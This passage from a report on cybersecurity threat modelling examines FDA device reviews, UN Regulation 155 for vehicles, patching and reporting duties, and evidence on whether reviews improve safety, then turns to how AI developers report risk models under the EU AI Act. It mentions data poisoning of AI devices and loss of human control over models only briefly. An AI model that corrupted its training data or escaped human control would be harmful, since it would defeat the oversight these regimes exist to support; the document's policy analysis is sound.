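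Blue Goat Cyber's *AMDM 2025 Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from CDRH FDA Software Reviewers* (2025), a set of slides, also ranks missing or incomplete threat modelling first, ahead of the SBOM, and attributes the ranking to FDA's reviewers. A year later, the SBOM came first in the same firm's count and the threat model was well down the list. The reviewers may have ranked the problems by importance rather than frequency, or manufacturers may have improved. Incomplete threat models are a recurring problem across the lists, but the lists are poor evidence of how common the problem is.

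### Where threat models fall short

Espinosa describes several gaps that recur in the letters. One is that the manufacturer never states that it assumes a hostile network. If the analysts for the bedside monitor rate forged readings as hard to send, the rating could rest on the monitor's own defences or on the hospital's firewall, and a reviewer who doesn't know which can't check it. Reviewers also challenged countermeasures that depend on the surroundings, such as screws, trained staff and controlled clinical settings.

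Some threat models cover the device only while it treats patients, leaving out stages such as the supply chain, software updates and disposal. These stages may be easier to attack. Someone who buys a discarded monitor, for example, can take it apart at leisure. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Deficiency* says that teams exclude service ports, factory test modes and update channels because they don't consider these part of the product that patients use. Another cause, it says, is that teams do the analysis once, early on, and never revise it as the design changes.

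Other threat models leave out the hospital's systems or the cloud, perhaps often because somebody else runs them. Hazelett warned in 2023 that a manufacturer that considers its device in isolation is likely to miss risks. With cloud services, the provider typically secures its data centres while the manufacturer decides who can log in to its software. If nobody writes down this division, each company may assume that the other is watching for stolen passwords. Reviewers accepted manufacturers using cloud providers but asked which company was responsible for each countermeasure. A reviewer quoted by Innolitics also asked what a device would do if its cloud service went down.

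A threat can also appear in the threat model but not in the risk assessment. In that case, nobody has rated it, chosen a countermeasure for it or decided whether the residual risk is acceptable. St. Jude Medical made a similar mistake when it never properly estimated the risk of its universal unlock code. A reviewer can easily find missing threats by comparing the two documents, and a manufacturer can easily prevent the problem by giving each threat a number and using it in both.

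The last gap concerns harm to several patients at once. One manufacturer ran its product on a cloud platform shared by many customers and stated, without an analysis, that the multi-patient harm view did not apply. The reviewer asked for a risk analysis to support this. One break-in to a shared platform could affect patients at every hospital using it, so the claim needed an explanation more than it would for a device used alone. The claim could still have been true if, for instance, the software had no influence on treatment.

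For devices that use AI, reviewers also noted missing threats such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

According to Blue Goat Cyber, reviewers pick about three connections from the architecture views, typically the wireless link, the service port and the update channel, and look for each one in the threat model instead of reading it from beginning to end. The firm doesn't explain how it knows this, but it would be a sensible method for a reviewer with limited time. Some support comes from Axel Wirth, chief security strategist at MedCrypt, who told RAPS (2025) that the most common problem he saw was inconsistent documents, such as a threat model that doesn't match the architecture diagrams.

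### A weak entry and its repair

The table shows an invented threat model entry for the bedside monitor, with its risk ratings, before and after a manufacturer answers FDA's letter.

| Part of the entry | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An attacker interferes with alarms | T-14: an attacker sends the central station false normal readings, so it sounds no alarm |
| Assumption | None | The attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages |
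| Location | Network | Connection C-2 in the global system view, between the monitor and the central station |
| Harm | Loss of data integrity | Nurses miss a cardiac arrest; the attack could affect all 24 monitors on the ward; severity catastrophic |
| Rating before countermeasures | Low likelihood, because the hospital has a firewall | High exploitability, because anyone on the network could do it with free tools |
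| Countermeasures | Secure communication using TLS | TLS 1.3 with AES-256-GCM encryption; a separate private key in each monitor; an alarm at the station after ten seconds without readings |
| Rating after countermeasures | Acceptable | Low exploitability, because the attacker would need a monitor's private key; severity unchanged; acceptable under criterion R-3 |
| Evidence | Penetration test passed | Test V-31: the station rejected altered and replayed readings. Test V-32: it sounded an alarm ten seconds after testers cut the connection |

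(TLS is the standard protocol for encrypting internet traffic, and AES-256-GCM is one of the ciphers it can use.)

Each change addresses an objection in Espinosa's list. Reviewers criticized harms described as effects on the system instead of on patients, ratings missing from before or after countermeasures, and mentions of TLS that didn't specify the ciphers.

The repaired entry also contains specific claims that the reviewer can challenge. For example, the reviewer could ask how the monitor protects its private key, or whether ten seconds is soon enough for a patient whose heart has stopped. The weak version contains almost no facts about the product, so the reviewer can't question it in this way.

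Filling in the repaired version could also reveal a fault in the monitor. If all the monitors share one key, the manufacturer can't truthfully write that each has its own, and would have to change the monitors as well as the document.

### Whether the letters reward paperwork

Manufacturers complain that they lose time over documents rather than security. Reed, who spoke for a manufacturer at an event covered by RAPS, said the information FDA asks for is most often already in the file, but his company had not shown the reviewer where to find it. A letter about such a problem can still stop the review clock. In Espinosa's count, 40 percent of the letters mentioned blank or draft documents, which are the manufacturer's fault but may have little to do with the device's security.

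Good record-keeping can also make a threat model look better than it is. Blue Goat Cyber claims, without giving data, that a model with 40 well-traced threats "almost always clears", while one with 200 generic threats and no tracing almost always draws an objection. If that is right, a manufacturer could satisfy a reviewer with 40 well-traced threats that leave out the most dangerous attack.

Another complaint is that reviewers ask for more than the guidance does, even though the guidance itself is not binding. In the 2024 webinar, an employee of the device maker Stryker said she kept hearing that a penetration test must be less than six months old, but had never seen this in writing. Hazelett confirmed that reviewers ideally look for a test from the past six months to a year. He called this a potential best practice and said that FDA considers the whole file. The guidance mentions annual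 testing only as an example.

FDA also applied its recommendations broadly at first. Another participant in 2024 wanted to change only the labelling of an already cleared device, with no effect on cybersecurity. Hazelett said the company still had to submit the full set of cybersecurity documents, because section 524B covered every new submission for a cyber device. FDA relaxed this requirement for such changes when it finalised the new section of its guidance in June 2025.

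A manufacturer that departs from FDA's recommendations has to persuade the reviewer within 180 days or start again, so following them is usually safer. Reed said his company had sometimes explained its reasoning to FDA in a separate filing, so manufacturers can disagree, though it takes more work.

In the reviewers' defense, they can't judge a countermeasure that the manufacturer has described only in general terms. According to Espinosa, they repeatedly wrote that "only a high level description was provided". One manufacturer said its device used passwords but gave no rules for them. A four-digit code shared by every device would count as a password, but it gives far less protection than a long password unique to each device. Similarly, older versions of TLS allow both strong and weak ciphers.

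Reviewers usually have only the documents to judge by, because FDA doesn't attack the device itself. The details they ask for should also be easy to provide, since an engineer who has built an encrypted connection has already chosen a cipher. If nobody at the company can name the cipher, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the rest of the file.

This argument is convincing for details that affect how hard an attack would be, such as ciphers, keys and password rules. These account for many of the objections. Seventy percent of the letters faulted vague countermeasures, and one did so nine times. But the argument does not justify unwritten expectations, or stopping the review clock because a reviewer couldn't find a document that was in the file, which a phone call could solve. If FDA wants recent penetration tests, it can state the age limit in its guidance, so that manufacturers can plan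 for it and object to it.

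## 2023 to 2026: Keeping the threat model current after approval

Threat models go out of date once a product is on sale, because researchers find new flaws and attackers get better tools. Both regimes therefore require manufacturers to keep managing security after approval. Device makers in the US must offer patches and report some fixes to the FDA. Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to keep their risk assessments current and report to an authority at least once a year.

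### Patching a device already on sale

The U.S. Code requires the maker of a cyber device (roughly, one with software and any means of connecting to the internet) to send FDA a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time". The maker includes the plan in its premarket submission, so FDA can question the plan before the device goes on sale.

In its 2026 guidance, FDA recommends that the plan name the staff responsible, the sources they will check for new flaws, and how often they will check. The plan should also cover regular security testing, the time the company needs to develop a patch, and how quickly it can get the patch to devices. The law itself requires the plan to include coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and the two agree on when to publish it. FDA suggests procedures for flaws the manufacturer finds and for those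 that researchers and suppliers report.

The law also requires manufacturers to release patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle that they can justify. They must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks (risks of patient harm too high to accept) as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle.

FDA doesn't set a number of days for either speed. Each manufacturer proposes its own cycle, and FDA says the main consideration is risk. For example, a networked thermometer might have a longer cycle than a surgical robot. But an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other devices in the hospital, so FDA wants manufacturers to consider that risk too.

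FDA's terms are confusing because a "known unacceptable" vulnerability may present only a controlled risk, which FDA defines as acceptable. This is probably because FDA also wants regular patches for flaws that can't yet hurt anyone, partly to keep the software easy to support.

The duty is to make patches available. A manufacturer that releases one on time has complied even if half its customers never install it.

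### New versions, old versions and three metrics

FDA recommends that manufacturers update the threat model whenever they learn of new threats, vulnerabilities, assets or harms, because they can use it to trace a flawed component only if the model still matches the product. Section 524B doesn't explicitly require these updates.

FDA also recommends assessing each vulnerability separately for every version still in use, including versions no longer on sale. If only some hospitals have installed an update, the same flaw may be harmless in one group of devices and dangerous in the other. In its 2016 guidance, FDA also recommends that manufacturers check their other products for the same flaw, including those still in development.

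To show how well all this works, FDA asks manufacturers to track at least three measures, or something equivalent:

- the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that they have patched
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it
- the time from releasing a patch to installing it on every device in use, as far as they know.

Suppose a company identified 20 vulnerabilities and patched 18 of them, taking 40 days on average. Hospitals then took another 200 days on average to finish installing each patch. The company's 90 percent patch rate and 40-day average look good, but some of its devices stayed exposed for about eight months.

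FDA sets no targets for these measures, and the percentage of vulnerabilities patched can mislead. A company that hardly looks for vulnerabilities may find only two, patch both and report 100 percent. To notice this, a reviewer would need to compare the figure with the company's testing schedule.

### What a device maker has to report

A general FDA rule on corrections and removals, 21 CFR Part 806, covers fixes that reduce a risk to health. It also applies to devices sold before section 524B took effect. The table lists the main reports to FDA that can involve a vulnerability.

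| Report to FDA | When | Required or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or removal to reduce a risk to health (Part 806) | Within 10 working days of starting it | Required, but FDA may not enforce this for vulnerabilities |
| Death, serious injury or certain malfunctions (Part 803) | Usually within 30 days of learning of it | Required |
| Annual report for a device with a PMA | Every year | Required; FDA recommends what to include on vulnerabilities |
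| The three metrics | In the next premarket submission or PMA annual report | Recommended |

For vulnerabilities, Part 806 reports are generally needed only for uncontrolled risks, and FDA does not intend to enforce even those if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

1. It knows of no deaths or serious harm linked to the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells users, identifies interim protections and makes a plan to fix the problem.
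3. Within 60 days, it distributes a fix that it has checked.
4. It actively takes part in an organisation through which companies share information about threats to medical devices, and gives that organisation its notices to customers.

FDA requires less reporting from manufacturers that fix vulnerabilities quickly and share information about them. In one of its examples, a researcher finds that a fixed password in an implant's software would let a stranger reprogram the implant. The manufacturer sends out an emergency patch within 60 days but still has to report to FDA because it doesn't belong to an information-sharing organisation.

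A 510(k) device has no equivalent of the PMA annual report. If its maker has no uncontrolled risks to report and never changes the device enough to need a new submission, FDA may never see its metrics.

### The yearly report on vehicles

Regulation 155 is more explicit, because a manufacturer must keep its risk assessment current to have its cybersecurity management system (CSMS) certified. The manufacturer must continually monitor for new attacks and vulnerabilities, including in vehicles already on the road, and check that its existing countermeasures still work. It must also be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers.

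The manufacturer reports the results to the approval authority or its technical service at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". The report must cover new attacks, confirm that the countermeasures in the manufacturer's vehicles are still effective, and describe any further action the manufacturer has taken. The authority or technical service must verify the information and, if necessary, require the manufacturer to fix any countermeasures that no longer work.

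How much this reporting adds depends on how carefully the authority checks it, since a company could send almost the same confirmation every year. Italy's Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili evaluates each report in writing and looks at how the manufacturer keeps its evidence. It also audits the CSMS at least every 12 months. A manufacturer fails the monitoring requirement if it has no source of information about threats, nobody assigned to monitoring, or monitoring staff without the right skills.

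To renew its three-year certificate, the manufacturer has to apply early enough for the authority to finish a new assessment. In Italy, renewal means repeating the whole audit.

If the reporting or the response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw the certificate. The company could then lose its vehicle approvals as well, so an authority would probably hesitate to withdraw a certificate over one inadequate report. The regulation also lets the authority take the milder step of demanding a remedy, but it doesn't provide for fines.

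### One Bluetooth flaw in a pump and a car

Shared components can bring the same flaw into very different products, as when Bluetooth software brought the SweynTooth flaws into medical devices. The following example is invented.

In a hypothetical case, a chip supplier sells the same Bluetooth software to the maker of an insulin pump and to a carmaker, which uses it for hands-free calls. A researcher finds that a malformed message lets anyone within radio range take over the Bluetooth chip without pairing. The supplier privately tells both customers about the flaw on day 0. The researcher plans to publish it on day 90.

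**Finding the affected products.** The pump maker searches its software bills of materials (SBOMs) and finds the flawed software in two versions of the pump. Both versions accept a dose command only with cryptographic proof that it came from the patient's phone. The Bluetooth chip checks that proof in the older version, and the motor controller checks it in the newer one. Regulation 155 doesn't require an SBOM, so a carmaker without one would have to ask its suppliers where they have used the software.

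**Revising the threat models.** Both companies had already listed the relevant threats, so they mostly have to change the ratings and the assumptions behind them. The car's risk values come from the example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434.

| Threat | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Older pump: a stranger orders an overdose | Low exploitability; controlled | High exploitability, because the attacker now controls the chip that checks commands; uncontrolled |
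| Newer pump: a stranger orders an overdose | Low exploitability; controlled | Unchanged, because the motor controller still rejects false commands |
| Both pumps: a stranger shuts down the radio | Medium exploitability; controlled | High exploitability; still controlled, because the background dose continues |
| Car: a stranger listens through the hands-free microphone | Very low feasibility, major privacy impact; risk value 1 | High feasibility; risk value 4 |
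| Car: a stranger sends false brake commands | Very low feasibility, severe safety impact; risk value 2 | Low feasibility, because only the gateway to the brakes still stands in the way; risk value 3 |

If the pump maker had given both versions a single rating, it would have missed the difference between them. The newer design also follows FDA's advice to consider whether a device needs extra protection in case Bluetooth itself is flawed.

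In the car, the eavesdropping risk rises more than the brake risk. The carmaker should still retest the gateway, because it used to be one of two barriers and is now the only one.

On day 25, the pump maker tells patients with the older version to switch off Bluetooth and use the pump's buttons to give doses. This meets FDA's 30-day condition, but the researcher does not plan to publish until day 90. Even a vague warning might prompt attackers to look for the flaw in other companies' products, which may not have patches yet. The manufacturer can leave out technical details, but FDA wants the notice to describe the vulnerability and its possible effects.

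**Patching the pump.** The manufacturer releases a patch on day 55. Patients have to switch Bluetooth back on to receive it, because the pump updates through the phone app. The pump therefore needs to check the manufacturer's digital signature somewhere other than the compromised chip. Ideally, the patch also moves the command check to the motor controller. If it only fixes the malformed-message flaw, another flaw in the chip could allow an overdose again.

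FDA does not intend to enforce the Part 806 reporting requirement if the company meets all four conditions. But on day 25, the company can't be sure that the patch will be ready by day 60. Warning patients arguably starts a correction, which would make the report due around day 39, so a cautious manufacturer would file it.

**Patching and reporting on the car.** The carmaker has no deadline in days, but it must deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe". The Italian authority expects it to set its own deadlines by severity, justify them and monitor whether it meets them. Suppose the carmaker sends a patch to its cars on day 80. If it filed its last annual report just before day 0, the authority might not hear about the flaw for almost a year, unless the carmaker decides that an early report is "relevant", a term the regulation leaves open. The carmaker must also notify the authority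 of any modification to the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance or the required documents, and this patch may qualify.

The pump maker works to specific deadlines and may not have to report anything. The carmaker does have to report, though it largely decides when.

### Penalties and the Illumina settlement

According to FDA, a device maker that breaks the rules on secure processes and patches commits a "prohibited act" under section 301(q) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The government can then seek a court injunction or fines, and can also prosecute. The pump maker in the example would have risked all three if it had ignored the flaw.

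Section 301(q) covers only that part of section 524B, not the duties to submit a plan and an SBOM. The law also requires manufacturers to submit a plan but does not expressly require them to follow it. A company that promised monthly checks and never made them would therefore more clearly have broken the law if it had also failed to release patches or maintain its processes.

FDA has other grounds for action. It warned in 2016 that a device with an uncontrolled risk may violate the Act if the manufacturer does nothing about the risk, and it based its 2017 letter to Abbott on general quality rules.

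The best-known recent penalty came from the US Department of Justice rather than FDA. On 31 July 2025 the department announced that Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. The department alleged that Illumina sold federal agencies systems with software vulnerabilities between February 2016 and September 2023, lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing them, and falsely claimed that its software met cybersecurity standards. No court ruled on the allegations. A former employee, Erica Lenore, brought the original lawsuit and received $1.9 million of the settlement.

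The case did not depend on section 524B, which took effect only six months before the end of that period. The government argued that it had paid for security it did not get, and that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Such cases give employees who know about neglected vulnerabilities a financial reason to come forward. They also reach problems that a reviewer can't see in a premarket file, such as a security team with too few staff. But the False Claims Act protects government money, so it's of little use against a manufacturer that sells only to private buyers.

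The settlement could affect how candidly companies write their threat models, because a threat model that lists weaknesses the company never fixed is useful evidence for a whistleblower. That should encourage companies to fix what they find, but it might also tempt some to write less down.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often regulators enforce the continuing duties. FDA publishes warning letters, but a company can resolve an inspector's findings before the agency sends one. A vehicle authority that withdraws an approval must notify the other countries that apply Regulation 155, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the public. The annual reports aren't public either, so an authority could reject one and order a remedy without anyone else finding out.

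### Products that outlive their support

Hospitals and drivers often keep products longer than manufacturers want to maintain the software. FDA recommends that device makers tell users when support will end, if the date is known, and warn them that the risk will probably grow afterwards. It also recommends that manufacturers have a process, agreed and communicated in advance, for transferring the remaining risk to users.

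A hospital with its own security staff might be able to isolate an old monitor from the network, but a patient with an unsupported insulin pump can do little except switch off the radio or ask for a new pump. FDA doesn't say what should happen if the user can't take on the risk.

Support for a component can also end long before support for the device does. If the Bluetooth supplier in the example went out of business, the pump maker might be unable to correct the flaw. FDA therefore wants manufacturers to plan how they would replace such components, and suggests they consider arranging to get the source code if the supplier ends support.

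Regulation 155 goes further on paper, because the CSMS must cover a vehicle type until the last one is off the road, which could take decades for a popular car. But the Italian authority's methods, which follow the UN interpretation document, let the CSMS include a process for ending support. That process may involve disconnecting functions that the law doesn't require. For example, the carmaker could eventually turn off hands-free calling in its oldest cars so that attackers can't use it to get into the car's systems, though drivers would lose a feature they had paid for.

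Once the ten-year duty to keep approval documents ends, a company could lawfully discard the original risk assessment while many of the cars it covers are still in use.

Authorities also have less leverage by then. Withdrawing an approval stops sales of new vehicles but doesn't patch old ones. A manufacturer that still sells other models has a reason to protect its certificate, but one that has gone out of business does not.

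## 2024 to 2026: Evidence on whether the reviews make products safer

Both regimes require manufacturers to spend time and money, but no published study seems to isolate how much safer the reviews make their products. The evidence consists of audits of FDA's procedures, counts of flaws and warnings, and a few cases of products that turned out to be vulnerable.

### What the auditors examined

The closest look at the review itself is *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity Into the Premarket Review*, a 2018 report by the inspector general of HHS, FDA's parent department. Auditors interviewed FDA staff and examined 22 submissions for networked devices that FDA had cleared or approved in 2016, along with the reviewers' notes.

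The auditors found that reviewers often asked for more information and applied what they learned from one product to others. If FDA knew of a threat to one company's heart device, for example, it considered the same threat in similar devices from other companies. But FDA had "almost always" accepted the cybersecurity of networked devices in the end, because manufacturers sent enough extra information. The reviewers' questions may have led manufacturers to improve their devices, or only their submissions. The sample can't show which, because it was not representative and every device in it had passed. The 2016 submissions are also a poor guide to reviews today, because FDA has since added cybersecurity to its acceptance checklist and its reviewers' template, as the auditors recommended.

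Congress ordered another audit in the law that created section 524B. The resulting report, GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), examined whether hospitals and others had trouble getting federal help, whether agencies had dealt with that trouble, how well the agencies coordinated, and whether they lacked legal powers. It did not test whether premarket review makes devices safer. GAO began the audit in March 2023, the month section 524B took effect, which was too early for such a test.

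The report gives a rough baseline, citing an FBI notice that 53 percent of connected devices in hospitals, medical and otherwise, had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022. Yet government data on hospital incidents did not show medical devices among the most common ways attackers got in. If vulnerabilities are widespread but attacks through them are uncommon, better reviews could remove many vulnerabilities without a visible fall in attacks.

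Nobody seems to have measured how much time or money the reviews themselves take, either. The Italian vehicle authority's figure of 17 days is a maximum, and S&P Global Mobility's estimate of more than $1 million is for adapting an existing car, not for getting it reviewed.

### Why counts of flaws and warnings mislead

Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, collected all 18 cybersecurity alerts that FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Grouped by date, they look like good news for section 524B:

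| Period | FDA alerts |
|---|---|
| June 2013 to December 2017 | 4 |
| 2018 to 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 1 |

FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, which has news up to June 2026, lists no later alert. But the period without alerts began after one in September 2022, before Congress passed the law. Most devices in use in 2023 and 2024 must have been older than the law, so the law can't explain why they prompted no alerts. FDA decides when a flaw deserves an alert, and its practice may have changed.

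By contrast, Medcrypt (2025) reports that the rate of US government advisories on flaws in medical devices has risen by 386 percent since 2016. The company attributes the rise to growing transparency, which is plausible. Section 524B may also contribute, because it requires manufacturers to plan for disclosing flaws. The law could therefore make devices safer while increasing the number of published flaws.

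FDA also gives totals for its cybersecurity team's first ten years, including 479 vulnerabilities, 68 recalls and 13 incidents. These figures measure the team's workload, not whether the average device became more secure.

A product's age also distorts comparisons. Suppose two pumps are equally secure, one launched at the start of 2017 and the other at the start of 2025, and researchers find one flaw a year in each. By the end of 2026, they will have found ten flaws in the older pump and two in the newer one. Comparing the flaws found in each pump's first two years on sale would correct for this. But if researchers now study new pumps more closely than they did in 2017, the newer pump will look less secure.

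Injury counts reveal little about whether the reviews make products safer, because FDA knows of no injuries from cybersecurity incidents involving the products in its alerts. That record may be incomplete. In *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012) searched FDA's databases of recalls and adverse events for security problems. They were somewhat reassured to find no breaches but concluded, according to RAPS, that FDA's monitoring was poorly suited to such events.

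Investigators can also miss an attack. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar, 2026) reports a simulation in which digital forensics practitioners investigated a case of domestic abuse whose victim relied on a connected insulin pump and hearing aids. The practitioners routinely overlooked the medical devices. In a real case, an overdose caused by an attacker might be recorded as a pump fault or a patient's mistake.

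### How a study could isolate the effect

Section 524B left no obvious comparison group, because it applied to every new submission for a cyber device from 29 March 2023. Researchers could still take similar devices that manufacturers submitted shortly before and after that date, give independent testers equal time with each, and compare how many flaws the testers find and how easy those flaws are to exploit. Devices have plenty of room to improve, since 92 percent of the attacks analysed in *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* had low complexity.

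Such a study would have its own bias if some companies rushed in weak submissions before the deadline. It would also measure the effect of the whole law, not just the reviews, because a manufacturer that expects FDA to read its threat model may write it carefully and fix the product before a reviewer sees anything. To isolate the reviewers' contribution, FDA could count how often an additional-information letter led to a change in the device and how often it led only to a change in the documents. The agency receives the manufacturers' answers, so it should have much of the data, but it does not seem to have published such a count.

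RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study of device faults in general, which followed high-risk devices after approval. Manufacturers had recalled 35.2 percent of the devices by July 2025, and 71.7 percent of the recalls had causes that arose before approval. Half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval. If security flaws take as long to surface, many devices reviewed under section 524B have not been on sale long enough for a fair test of the reviews.

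### Public summaries of machine-learning devices

FDA publishes summaries of many devices it authorises. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of security work in summaries for devices that use machine learning, with data up to April 2025. FDA had authorised more than 1,016 such devices by December 2024.

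For over 65 percent of the devices, the manufacturer either gave no information about how it assessed security or used a method that the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, but mentions have become more common since then.

The summaries contain only information that FDA can release, so the 65 percent may include devices whose manufacturers sent the agency a full threat model that the summary never mentions. The figure also combines missing information with weak methods, so it isn't the share of devices that nobody assessed. The researchers set a high bar for methods, considering even established techniques insufficient for connected machine-learning devices and proposing their own tools instead.

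The premarket guidance FDA issued in 2014 may have changed what manufacturers did, which would explain the increase since then. But some manufacturers may simply have started to mention work they were already doing.

In earlier work, the same team examined 15 machine-learning devices and judged that attackers could feed false data to 11 of them, often through other equipment. One eye-disease screening system used a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer, which had known vulnerabilities. The team worked from known flaws and device descriptions, so it identified possible attack routes but did not demonstrate successful break-ins.

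### Products found vulnerable after authorisation

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rhythm and blood pressure. In January 2025, US agencies warned that it contained a backdoor, a hidden function that lets outsiders bypass its security. The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor* reports that the warning came after a researcher disclosed the problem. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) warns that an attacker might be able to run software on the monitor and change its settings, and that staff could then respond wrongly to the readings. CISA found the backdoor, which contains a fixed internet address, in all three software versions it analysed.

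According to FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the monitor also sent patient data out of the hospital once it was online. An attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once, which is the danger that FDA's multi-patient harm view is meant to reveal. FDA knew of no attacks or injuries.

The monitor did not go through the current cybersecurity review. FDA cleared it on 28 June 2011, according to a copy of the agency's records published by Innolitics, three years before it issued its 2014 guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions. So the case shows how long an older product can stay on sale without a modern review, but not how well modern reviews work.

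A modern review might also have missed the backdoor. FDA now recommends a diagram of every external connection, and a complete diagram would have shown the connection to the fixed address. But if the manufacturer had left it out, by mistake or on purpose, someone would have had to record the monitor's network traffic to find it. The backdoor looks more like a threat missing from the threat model than a control that failed, because it let attackers bypass the monitor's defences. Outsiders can't be sure without seeing the manufacturer's analysis, if there was one.

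Also, FDA had authorised only a wired network connection, but some monitors on sale came with Wi-Fi or a mobile phone link. In July 2025 Contec released a patch that eliminated the threat by removing networking altogether, but staff now have to be at the bedside to see the readings.

The Medtronic MiniMed 600 insulin pumps, which an attacker could access during pairing, are even harder to classify. FDA issued its alert in September 2022, so these pumps were also on sale before section 524B took effect. The public warning is compatible with three explanations. Medtronic's analysts may never have considered a stranger nearby during pairing, which would be a missing threat. They may have listed the attack and accepted it because pairing is brief, in which case they perhaps misrated it. Or they may have relied on a control that did not work.

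A published hack of a recent car does not by itself show that the review failed. To judge that, outsiders would need to know whether an authority approved that type of car under Regulation 155, whether the manufacturer used the concession for older designs, and how its analysts rated the attack. The approval documents go into a secure UN database, and the detailed ratings may stay at the manufacturer's offices. The 2015 Jeep attack predates the regulation, so it can't test it.

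The part of the company that was attacked also matters. Unlike a break-in at a carmaker's payroll office, a break-in at the server that sends software to its cars could be a failure of vehicle review, because Annex 5 covers such servers.

### Whether manufacturers should publish their threat models

These cases would be easier to judge if outsiders could read the threat models, but regulators keep most of them confidential. Kohnfelder and Shostack want manufacturers to publish them. Their best argument is that customers need them to protect the systems around a product. A hospital choosing between two infusion pumps, for example, needs to know where each one sends its logs and which attacks the manufacturer expects the hospital to stop. Without the threat model, its staff have to work this out from the finished product and may guess wrong. Device makers that sell in the US already prepare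 threat models for FDA, so publishing them should take little extra work. Sharing them only with customers, or under confidentiality agreements, doesn't help a hospital that is still comparing products.

Outside readers might also notice threats that manufacturers and reviewers overlook. Straw and colleagues found that researchers studying medical device security mostly consider outside hackers and neglect abusive partners or carers, who may know the patient's password or own the account. They cite publicly recorded cases of domestic assault through remotely connected insulin pumps. A reviewer who looked only for unprotected connections could easily miss this threat, because the abuser uses the app as designed.

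The main objection to publishing a threat model is that it can show attackers which parts are worth attacking, what each defence assumes and which risks the manufacturer accepted. The attack potential method in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a sense of how much this could matter. The telematics attack described earlier scored 17 points (medium feasibility) before anyone published it, including 3 because the attacker needed restricted documents. If the carmaker published that information, the score would fall to 14, which is still medium. If the information also cut the attacker's work from a month to a week, the score would fall to 11, and the feasibility would be high.

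Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that if a threat model would help an attacker, the product probably has a real weakness that the manufacturer should fix instead of hiding. They add that determined attackers do their own research, citing Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's Natanz nuclear facility despite the secrecy around it. They would let manufacturers remove trade secrets and sensitive details before publication. But they concede that a published model with a missing or ineffective countermeasure invites attack, and that manufacturers can't always fix a product already on sale because it must stay compatible with older equipment.

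This reply is convincing for a product that the manufacturer can still change, but much weaker for the older Medtronic pumps that could not receive updates, or for an implant that only a surgeon can replace. Attackers could use the information immediately, while patients might wait months or years for a safer device. For such products, it would make more sense to give hospitals the threat model in confidence and publish it once few devices remain in use.

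Publication, like the risk of a whistleblower's lawsuit, could also tempt manufacturers to record fewer weaknesses, which would give the regulator a less complete document to review. Kohnfelder and Shostack's proposal partly avoids this by letting manufacturers publish an edited version and reserve the full one for the regulator.

Nobody seems to have measured whether publishing threat models leads to more attacks or more fixes. Kohnfelder and Shostack list a dozen precedents, including the risk analysis that Apple and Google published for their COVID exposure notifications, but none is for a medical device or a car. They also cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require a risk assessment in the technical documentation of many digital products from late 2027. They regard this as nearly a duty to publish, although putting an assessment in that documentation does not by itself make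 it public.

Regulators could start by giving independent researchers confidential access to the threat models of products that later proved vulnerable. The researchers could then find out, for example, whether Medtronic missed the pairing attack or knew about it and accepted the risk.

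## 2025 and 2026: AI developers begin to report threat models to authorities

Developers of the most capable AI models now have to document how they deal with catastrophic risks, and authorities receive some of this documentation. The EU's AI Act has applied to these developers since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Unlike device and vehicle manufacturers, AI developers don't need approval under these laws before they release a model.

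### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

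The detail on threat models is in a voluntary Code of Practice, since Article 55 does not mention them. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop the Code. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance another way, with less certainty that the authorities will accept it.

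The Code's Safety and Security chapter comes close to requiring a threat model. A developer has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk it identifies, the developer must write scenarios and then do "systemic risk modelling", which means setting out the pathways that could lead to the harm. The glossary says many people call this threat modelling, but the Code doesn't use that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

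The developer then estimates how likely and severe the harm is and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance. FDA, by contrast, has abandoned probability estimates for attacks on medical devices.

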